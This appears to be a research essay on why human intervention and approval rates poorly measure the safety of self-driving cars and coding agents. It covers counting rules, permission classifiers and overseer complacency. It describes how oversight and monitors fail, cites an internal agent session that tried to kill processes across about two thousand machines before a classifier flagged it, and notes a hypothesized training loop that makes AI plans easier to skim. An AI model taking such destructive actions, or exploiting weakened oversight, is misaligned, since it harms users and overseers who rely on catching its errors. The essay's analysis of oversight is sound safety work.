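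Tesla's customers may be shifting toward harder driving too. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the owner has to watch throughout. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reads Tesla's safety reports as showing that the off-highway share of miles driven with the software rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in the October report. Motorhead, a critic of the company, also argues that collisions per mile have increased.

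The same arithmetic applies to collisions as to interventions, and it limits how large an increase the shift toward city driving can explain. If city driving is twice as risky per mile as highway driving, raising the city's share of miles from 36% to 42% raises the overall collision rate by 4%. If it is ten times as risky, the rate rises by 13%. Even if every collision happened in the city, the rate would rise by only a sixth. A bigger increase would need another cause, such as harder driving within the city or worse software.

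### Which tasks and which users

The mix of tasks also affects how often humans intervene with AI agents, but harder tasks don't always lead to more intervention. Anthropic sampled tool calls from outside customers' agents and found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code. That fell to 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

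Anthropic offers two likely explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more freedom.

Suppose complex tasks account for 20% of an agent's calls one year and 60% the next, and the rest are for simple tasks. Human involvement would fall from 83% to 75%, even though people supervised each kind of task exactly as before, because the agent would be doing more of the work that people check least. The fall could be mistaken for growing safety when the agent's work had become less safe, since a mistake in a complex task may well do more damage.

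Anthropic treats these percentages as upper bounds because Claude sometimes overstated human involvement in its labels. Involvement also includes people who were only giving instructions, so it is broader than intervention.

In Claude Code, people are more likely to interrupt as tasks get more complex. So a shift toward harder tasks could lower the rate of human involvement per tool call while raising the rate of interruptions. An analyst can't correct for task difficulty by assuming that it always moves both rates in the same direction.

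The mix of users matters in the same way. Claude Code users who have had around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupt in about 9%. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the average is 7%. If the number of users then doubles, and all the new users are beginners who use the product as much as everyone else, the average falls to 6%, even though neither the model nor any user's behavior has changed.

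Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. This influx would raise an intervention rate that counts approvals, because new users approve more actions by hand.

Newcomers may also be less able to check an agent's work. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. If these users make up a growing share, interruptions could fall partly because fewer people can tell when the code is wrong.

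### What separate and standardised rates repair

The obvious remedy is to stop pooling unlike things. A *stratified* rate is a separate rate for each kind of road, task or user. A *standardised* rate combines the separate rates again, but with the same weights every year:

$$R_{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k^{*} R_k$$

Here $w_k^{*}$ is a fixed share for each kind of exposure. If easy and hard roads each get half the weight, the rate for the company in the first example rises from 0.55 to 0.66, which makes the 20% deterioration visible again.

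The choice of weights matters when the separate rates move in opposite directions. Suppose the cars improve on easy roads, where the rate falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and get slightly worse on hard ones, where it rises from 1.00 to 1.02. With equal weights, the standardised rate falls from 0.55 to 0.535. With nine tenths of the weight on hard roads, it rises from 0.91 to 0.923. For a deployment decision, the sensible weights are the shares of easy and hard driving the cars will do in service.

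Some companies already publish collision figures by road type. Tesla separates highway from non-highway driving, which Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls a good start. Tesla's *Article 39* compares supervised driving with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, for each class of road. It reports major collision rates that are 40% to 69% lower under supervised driving, depending on the road class, a range that a single average would hide. Because these miles are supervised, the owners' interventions contribute to the result. Anthropic could similarly publish an intervention rate for each of its four classes of task complexity.

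Splitting the data makes each part smaller, though. In the second year of the example, the company drove only 10,000 hard miles and had 12 interventions on them. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, so the true rate could be from 0.6 to 2.1 per 1,000 miles. That range includes the previous year's 1.0. Because the company avoided hard roads, it no longer has enough data to tell whether its cars got worse on them. And if it never drove in snow, it can't estimate a rate for snow, whatever weights it uses.

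The categories can also be too coarse. Paz and colleagues recommend separating results by road type, and sort their routes into ordinary roads and shared spaces such as alleys and pedestrian walkways. But the campus had the same roads in summer and autumn with different numbers of people on them, so a comparison by road type alone would still have made the cart look worse. A company can also divide miles by crowding, weather and time of day, but each division leaves fewer miles in each category.

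Even a perfect adjustment for exposure leaves detection and recording as uncertain as before.

Outsiders can't make most of these adjustments with the data California publishes. In February 2026 the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, including miles travelled in both testing and deployment. That would restore the missing miles to the record, but calculating a rate for each road type would also require the miles driven on each type.

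## What counts as an intervention, and who decides

Two companies with equally good cars and equally alert drivers could drive the same roads and still publish different intervention rates if they count different takeovers. In California, the state writes the rule for which takeovers to report, and the companies apply it. No such rule exists for coding agents, and both the vendor and the user can change how often a person gets a chance to step in.

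### Four rates from one log

Suppose a test fleet drives 100,000 miles and its automated mode disengages 100 times. In 30 cases, the driver wanted to drive, for instance to park for lunch. In 40, the driver took over as a precaution, but the car would have handled the situation safely. In 20, the software was working as designed but dangerously misjudged the traffic. In the last 10, a component or program failed and put the car in danger.

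| Counting rule | Events recorded | Rate per 1,000 miles | Hazards among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any switch-off | 100 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Suspected danger | 70 | 0.7 | 30 |
| Real danger | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Malfunction only | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

A company that switched from recording suspected danger to recording only real danger would report a 57% fall with no change on the road.

A stricter rule can make the published rate a better or worse measure of the hazards that drivers caught, but the rate falls either way. In the formula $R = h \cdot d \cdot r + f$, moving from "any switch-off" to "real danger" improves the measure by reducing $f$, the unnecessary interventions, to zero. Moving on to "malfunction only" worsens it by cutting $r$, the share of caught hazards that are recorded, from 1 to a third.

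### California's old definition

When California drew up its first testing rules, Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) noted that companies would have to log when and why the autonomous function was shut off. The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over at once. A further clause covered driverless cars.

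Much depends on whether "required" covers only real danger or also suspected danger. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* took the broader view, describing the reports as covering cases in which the driver suspected a problem. The regulator, the California DMV, later went further in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules, writing that the old rule had covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, though the text of the old rule doesn't support that.

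Companies' figures differed widely from the start. The first reports covered October 2014 to November 2015, and Consumer Watchdog listed 625 disengagements in 935 miles for Bosch, 106 in 1,485 for Nissan and 341 in 424,331 for Google. Bosch's rate, one every 1.5 miles, was more than 800 times Google's, one every 1,244 miles. In 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum, nine companies reported a total of 2,578 disengagements. Waymo had only 124 but drove over 95% of the miles, so the other eight companies averaged at least one about every 14 miles.

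Most of that gap probably reflects better software and different roads, but the figures can't show how much came from different readings of the rule. Google also chose which events to highlight. In a passage quoted in Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, it reported that disengagements that required the driver to take manual control immediately fell from one every 785 miles to one every 5,318 within a year. The company also stressed that it wasn't trying to minimise disengagements, because it wanted to learn from them.

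Cruise reported no disengagements in 2023, although its cars drove roughly 583,000 test miles with a driver on board. At the rate Waymo reported for its own supervised miles that year, Cruise would have had about 34 disengagements. Cruise's supervised cars may have done far better than Waymo's, but more plausibly the two companies were counting different things.

The US Department of Transportation studied the reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that drivers had started 86% of the disengagements. Most entries therefore began with a driver's judgement, and the company then had to judge whether safety had required the takeover. The reviewers of the Munich van used recordings to sort the cautious takeovers from the necessary ones, but only 4% of these reports had distinct descriptions of what happened, so an outsider would have had little information to do the same.

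### From a wider definition to none

California first planned to collect more disengagement data. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department published its proposals in April 2025 and held a hearing that June, attended by manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates and local transport agencies. The marked-up draft in the California DMV's *Express Terms* would have counted as a disengagement any deactivation that the test driver determined to be "appropriate", which comes close to counting every switch-off. It would have exempted planned tests and arrivals at the edge of the car's operating area.

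The draft also called for reporting the software version running at the time and a main cause, chosen from a detailed list that separated faults in perception, prediction and motion planning. The state could then have matched each takeover to a software release.

According to the California DMV, the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and argued that many disengagements happen for discretionary or routine reasons. The department accepted this argument and abolished disengagement reporting, saying it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules, which date from 28 April 2026.

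The companies had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make the department's reason wrong. Zhao and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about the disengagement rate six years earlier.

### What companies report now

The closest replacement is a count of takeovers in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The failure must be a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of that work. Degraded performance can count as such a failure.

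The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes the other measures. Most of them also apply to commercially deployed cars, which the disengagement reports did not cover.

| Measure | Which vehicles | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failures | Mainly cars tested with a driver | A takeover in response to a malfunction |
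| Immobilisations | Driverless cars | A stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it |
| Hard braking | Cars under testing permits only | A sharp drop in speed on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph |
| Collisions | All | Crashes in California, in the federal reporting format |
| Miles | All | Distance driven in autonomous mode |

The adopted text still requires hard-braking reports, but in fewer cases. The California DMV requires a report when the automated system cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. An earlier draft set the threshold at 0.5 g (4.9 metres per second squared) with a drop of 7 miles per hour (3.1 metres per second) within one second, so the physical threshold barely changed. The larger change is that the adopted text excludes slower city streets,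 based on their speed limit. The California DMV explained that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public.

Even so, this measure leaves a company the least room for judgement, because software can apply the threshold to the car's own speed record. But the measure can't count hazards the car failed to notice, because the car doesn't brake for them.

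Immobilisations have a less definite boundary. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly cites the episode to illustrate the problem, but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips. Under the definition, a car that sets off again by itself hasn't been immobilised, however long it blocked the lane. It is less clear whether a car counts as immobilised if a remote assistant gets it moving. The definition requires someone to retrieve or drive the car, but the reporting rule lists a remote command among the ways to clear a stopped car.

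### Testing the new count

The new count improves on the old one. It leaves out precautionary takeovers, which made up a fifth of the disengagements in the Munich tests, so a company no longer looks worse for telling its drivers to take over early, as a careful company should. Companies report monthly instead of annually, and they cannot omit a failure because a simulation predicted no harm. The California DMV can also ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before an event.

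The new rule is unclear when the system drives badly but nothing has broken. Suppose a car detects a cyclist, wrongly predicts that she will stop, and pulls out, forcing the driver to brake. Every component and program has run as designed. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required the driver to act. The new rule counts it only if the manufacturer decides that a poor prediction is a malfunction. One company could reasonably count it because the system failed to drive reliably, and another could leave it out. In the example of the 100 switch-offs, the first company would report 30 events and the second 10.

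The old rule also relied on the manufacturer's judgement. Manufacturers had to decide whether a takeover had been necessary for safety, whereas under the new rule they have to decide what caused it. The cause is easier to determine from engineering logs but matters less for safety, because a car that makes a wrong decision with high confidence can hurt someone just as badly as one with a failed sensor.

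Manufacturers also have a reason to prefer the narrow answer. When they apply for a permit to test without a driver, the California DMV requires them to list the previous year's system failures and fully describe the causes. The department can demand sensor data, which might deter a company from misdescribing a failure it has reported, but it may never learn of a takeover that the company didn't class as a failure.

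Engineers haven't settled what a reportable failure is, either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists an August 2026 proposal to reword the guidance on this at UNECE, the UN body that develops international vehicle regulations. The existing wording includes a failure in an actuator that the driving system uses, such as a steering motor. The proposed wording would include a hardware failure only if it compromised the system's ability to do the whole driving task. A broken motor with a working backup would count under the existing wording but arguably not under the proposed one.

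The form that companies fill in may not help an outsider check their decisions. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has a column for causes, with codes from 1 for a software issue to 9 for a collision. The instructions call for both a plain-language description and the codes, so some entries may be just a single digit. The form has no field for who started the takeover, which companies had to report under the old rule. The federal study couldn't have calculated its 86% from reports like these.

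A count under the new rule still gives a minimum for the hazard rate, but that minimum is lower than before wherever companies leave out dangerous misjudgements.

The change also breaks the time series. The last full year of disengagement reports ended on 30 November 2025, and companies must start reporting system failures 120 days after the new regulations take effect. The rules include no period when companies report both counts, so nobody outside the companies can work out how to convert one count into the other.

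The break could be large. If every disengagement started by the car was a malfunction and none started by a driver was, the count would fall by 86%, based on the shares in the federal study. Waymo's 174 disengagements in 2025 would become about 24, and its rate would go from one every 19,000 miles to one every 138,000. The fall would be much smaller if most of the drivers were responding to malfunctions. A company that kept its full logs could show the size of the break by recounting an old year under the new rule and publishing both totals.

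### Permission rules that users write

With coding agents, the threshold for intervention can change before there is any intervention to record. A permission prompt gives the user a chance to intervene, but a Claude Code user can remove that chance in advance by writing an *allow-rule*, a line in the settings that approves every command of a certain kind.

According to Anthropic, by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can do most of what a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

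Each of these choices lowers the number of approvals and refusals without changing what the agent tries to do. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions that each trigger a prompt, and the user approves 97. If the user then writes an allow-rule that covers 60 of them, the same work produces 40 prompts and, if the refusals were spread evenly, about one refusal. Interventions by Xu's definition, which counts approvals, have fallen by 60%, and refusals have fallen by roughly the same proportion.

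The refusal rate also depends on the kind of request. Users refuse 3% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A combined refusal rate will fall if Claude presents fewer plans, and rise if users turn off single-action prompts but still review plans.

### Auto mode

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users who had chosen another default could keep it. In this mode a *classifier*, a separate automated check, does most of the reviewing that the user did before. An action goes through these steps:

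1. Claude proposes an action, such as running a command or sending code to a shared repository.
2. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. It ignores allow-rules broad enough to let any code run, since they would let commands skip the classifier.
3. If no rule settles the matter, the action goes to the classifier, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It has some context to judge by, such as whether a repository is public or whether a command would discard unsaved work.
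4. If the classifier passes the action, it runs and the user sees no prompt.
5. If the classifier blocks it, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, stay blocked unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

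Human approvals therefore fall by design, and they would fall just as far if the model had become more likely to take dangerous actions. The change may still be a good one, since auto mode caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in Anthropic's own tests, but the fall in approvals isn't evidence either way.

A block by the classifier isn't an intervention in the sense used here, because no person acts, but it may still stop a real hazard. One of Anthropic's internal sessions tried to kill processes across about two thousand machines in a computing cluster, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A log that records only human interventions could leave that event out. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block.

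To keep its figures comparable over time, a vendor has to publish separate counts of automated blocks, human refusals and the agent's questions to the user. A combined total would hide the shift from human refusals to automated blocks, and leaving out the blocks would make the agent look as if it had stopped proposing dangerous actions.

The block count also depends on a threshold, which the vendor controls. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. The number of blocks for the same set of actions depends on how strict the classifier is, so a falling block rate could mean either a safer agent or a more lenient classifier. Publishing the classifier's version with each figure would at least show when the classifier had changed.

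The few remaining approval prompts aren't comparable with the old ones either. In manual mode, most prompts concern routine commands, whereas these appear after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions in a session. If users refused 10% of these prompts, compared with 3% in manual mode, that wouldn't show that the agent had become more dangerous or its users more careful.

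## How overseers change as the system improves

Even if a company drives the same roads every year and counts every takeover by the same rule, its intervention rate can fall because the people watching have changed. Zhao and colleagues expected test drivers' detection probability ($d$ in the formula for the published rate) to fall as the software improved.

To catch a hazard, an overseer must pay attention, notice that something is wrong, recognise that it is dangerous and act in time. Better automation can make the overseer worse at each of these steps.

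### Paying attention

*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring by people who have come to rely on an automated system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research on it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, though complacency is milder when the task is simple.

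Relaxing is reasonable from the driver's point of view. After watching a car for fifty hours without needing to step in, the driver has good reason to expect the next hour to be uneventful, and will usually be right.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. Over the month, the drivers looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, so the car issued more reminders to apply force to the wheel. The drivers also learned to respond to the reminders faster, and fewer of them escalated to later stages.

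That second result is encouraging, but drivers could have produced it without getting better at catching hazards. The car measured attention by the force on the steering wheel, so a nudge counted as attention. A driver can learn when the reminders come and still miss a cyclist the car hasn't detected either.

### Noticing rare events

People also miss rare things when they are trying to find them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes studies of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching over a long period, from studies of *visual search*. Vigilance studies use brief signals that disappear, like road hazards, while visual search studies use images that stay in view until the searcher moves on, like airport X-rays. A permission prompt is closer to an X-ray, since it stays on the screen until someone answers it.

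Searchers miss rare targets even when they have no time limit. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

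| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction allowed | False alarms, no correction allowed | Tools missed, correction allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, misses tripled as tools became rarer, and false alarms almost vanished. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that searchers demand more evidence before they report a target and give up sooner when they don't see one. If overseers of AI systems did the same, they would adopt the stricter criterion described earlier and intervene less often even if the system hadn't changed.

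The number of missed targets can still fall as targets become rarer. In 1,000 images, the people who couldn't correct themselves would find 450 of 500 tools at the highest frequency and miss 50. At the lowest, they would find about 14 of 20 and miss about 6. Finds fall by 97% and misses by 88%, so someone counting only finds would overestimate the improvement but be right that there was one.

For extremely rare targets, even the direction is in doubt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose these averages hold right up to the cut-offs, and an item goes from 1% of bags to 0.15%. In 10,000 bags, players would then miss it 11 times instead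 of 8, although it had become nearly seven times rarer. (The very rare items may also have been harder to see, which would make rarity look more harmful than it is.)

Fleck and Mitroff drew a more hopeful conclusion from their results. People who could correct their answers missed only 10% of the rarest tools, which suggests that they had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. A coding agent's user sometimes has a similar second chance, because they can press the stop key to interrupt a long job they approved by mistake. But stopping the job can't restore a file the agent has already deleted, and a driver at 45 mph has very little time to reconsider.

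*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts a set of experiments that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

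### Recognising danger and acting on it

An attentive overseer may see what the system is doing without realising that the action is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), operators lose skills and awareness of the situation as an automated system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when an intervention matters most.

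They see signs of this among programmers. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code that passes its tests is correct. Beginners may never learn enough to judge the work. Breaks and reminders to concentrate won't help someone who can no longer recognize a mistake.

A driver who recognises a hazard may still not take over. The blog Safe Autonomy points out that the disengagement metric penalises a company for telling its drivers to take over early. In its hypothetical example, a test car runs a red light late at night. The driver, who has heard that the disengagement numbers need to look good, checks that nobody is coming and lets the car go through. Templeton likewise writes in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that the metric pushes companies toward unsafe testing.

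Neither offers evidence that a particular company did this, and Safe Autonomy says the pressure needn't be deliberate. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, report that some companies gave test drivers the opposite instruction, to take control as often as they felt necessary, including for comfort.

### Reaction times in the Californian reports

According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), California's disengagement reports for 2015 to 2017 recorded how quickly drivers took control after the car alerted them. This time is a measure of how ready the drivers were. Researchers put the average at 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, somewhat less than the 1.13 seconds an ordinary driver takes to brake.

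Dixit and colleagues analyzed drivers' reaction times from 165 system failures in Google's cars and 487 in Mercedes-Benz's. In both fleets, drivers reacted more slowly as the company accumulated miles, which the researchers attribute to growing trust in the cars.

The correlations were weak, at 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. Routes and software also changed as the miles accumulated, and either could have contributed to the correlations.

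These response times were also measured only from the moment the car raised an alert, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice a hazard unaided. A driver could respond to every alert within a second and still miss most of the hazards that trigger no alert.

Dixit and colleagues also found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more manual ones, which drivers start themselves, with a correlation of 0.73. They infer that drivers who often see the car fail trust it less and take over sooner. If so, fixing the failures that trigger automatic disengagements would also make drivers slower to intervene in failures that don't. But a month of difficult roads or poor software would also raise both rates, so the correlation can't establish that trust was the cause.

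Later data suggest that drivers don't always intervene less as the cars improve. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes research in which automatic disengagements became less frequent while the rate of manual ones stayed high, apparently because drivers still didn't trust the cars.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

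| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but never classifies her correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer away |

Uber had designed the software to leave such emergencies to the operator. The software delayed hard braking for a second in case the alarm was false, and didn't brake hard at all if a crash had become unavoidable. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

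The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, nobody had ever reprimanded her, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. An intervention log would not have recorded any of the time she spent looking away.

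Uber also had cameras recording the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash.

In autumn 2017 the company had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. The second person had monitored the car's path and made notes on a laptop. Now the driver also had to make notes on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. A change like this can lower the detection probability for a whole fleet even if the software stays the same.

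The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

One crash can't show that better software makes people less attentive. This operator chose to stream a show, and there is no record of how closely she watched the road in her first weeks. But the NTSB considers prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, and the case shows how badly oversight can fail even when the overseer is trained, paid and on camera.

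### One dangerous command among the prompts

Researchers can easily put a fake hazard in a permission prompt, but they can't safely put a real one in front of a test car on a public road. Anthropic used a fake hazard in a study it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

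The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, so we can calculate the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

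The testers would have added little as a backup. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. If an agent proposed dangerous commands at a steady rate, this decline would cut refusals by about 70%. The share of dangerous commands that got through would rise from about 83% to 95%, and anyone who tracked only refusals would think the agent had improved.

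The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and people who could lose a live database might be more careful. But the testers may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were in each group. A decline within one session is also different from the slower adaptation that might follow months of working with an improving agent.

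Anthropic makes and sells the product that did better in this test. Its post doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This omission casts more doubt on the classifier's 89% catch rate than on the human rate of 13.6%. People would still have approved most of the dangerous commands even if they had caught three times as many.

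Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

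The experiment helps interpret the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That rate doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The testers' performance is better evidence, since the right answer was always to refuse.

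Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read many of them. They reject plans more often than commands partly because a safe plan may still build the wrong thing. But people probably also give more thought to one substantial decision than to the fortieth request to run a command.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Evidence from regular users of Claude Code is more encouraging. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 study, reports that users let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions at first, and in over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

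Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation, because people who had stopped watching would interrupt less. The result with the paid testers also supports it indirectly. If approving each command catches few of the dangerous ones, users lose little protection when they stop doing it.

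There are also reasons to think oversight is weakening. A turn can contain any number of actions, and turns probably get longer when nobody has to approve each step. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, the interruption rate falls slightly with experience, from 0.5 to 0.45 per 100 actions. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger, as the reasons in Anthropic's sample showed. And an interruption usually comes after the agent has started to act, so it is more useful for limiting an hour of misguided editing than for stopping a single command that wipes a disk.

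New and experienced users may differ in more than experience. People who reach hundreds of sessions found that Claude Code worked well enough to keep using, and they may have watched it more closely from the start. Anthropic adds that the default settings required approval for every action, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

The data show that oversight is changing form. It is unknown whether the new form catches more hazards, because nobody has planted dangerous actions to test whether experienced users who supervise this way notice them.

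### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think fatigue is only part of the problem. They argue that reliable oversight depends on situational awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the field, and that extended use of AI systems wears down all three. An agent's user also has to get a job done while checking the agent's work, which arrives faster than anyone can review it. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that current ways of building and deploying agents make the problem worse.

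Training may also create a feedback loop that weakens oversight. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, such as approvals and complaints. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads fluently, the approval counts as a success. Training on many such approvals could favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user's review even more superficial.

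If overseers were becoming more acquiescent, a declining rate of disagreement would be evidence of weaker oversight rather than a safer system. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations track how often overseers disagree with an agent and treat a decline over time, or as the work gets more complex, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. They also expect agents to change too fast for people to keep up. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help only if people engage with them, and that wrong explanations can mislead.

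The paper explains why oversight might decline better than it shows how much oversight has declined. Some of its evidence comes from activities other than oversight, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and nobody has yet observed the hypothesized feedback loop from start to finish. The objection about adaptation also has some support, since Autopilot drivers learned to respond to reminders faster and experienced Claude Code users interrupt more. Still, the decline among Anthropic's testers took only about 50 prompts, which left them little time to adapt.

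If each request uses up some of the overseer's attention, an agent that asks less often might be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this in a small simulation with 125 proposed actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 error-free reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

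Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The curve also starts too high, since it assumes a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions.

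## When the system decides whether to ask for help

An escalation is counted only when the system being judged decides to ask for help. The detection probability $d$ then describes how well the system notices its own problems, and the count leaves out every mistake it makes confidently.

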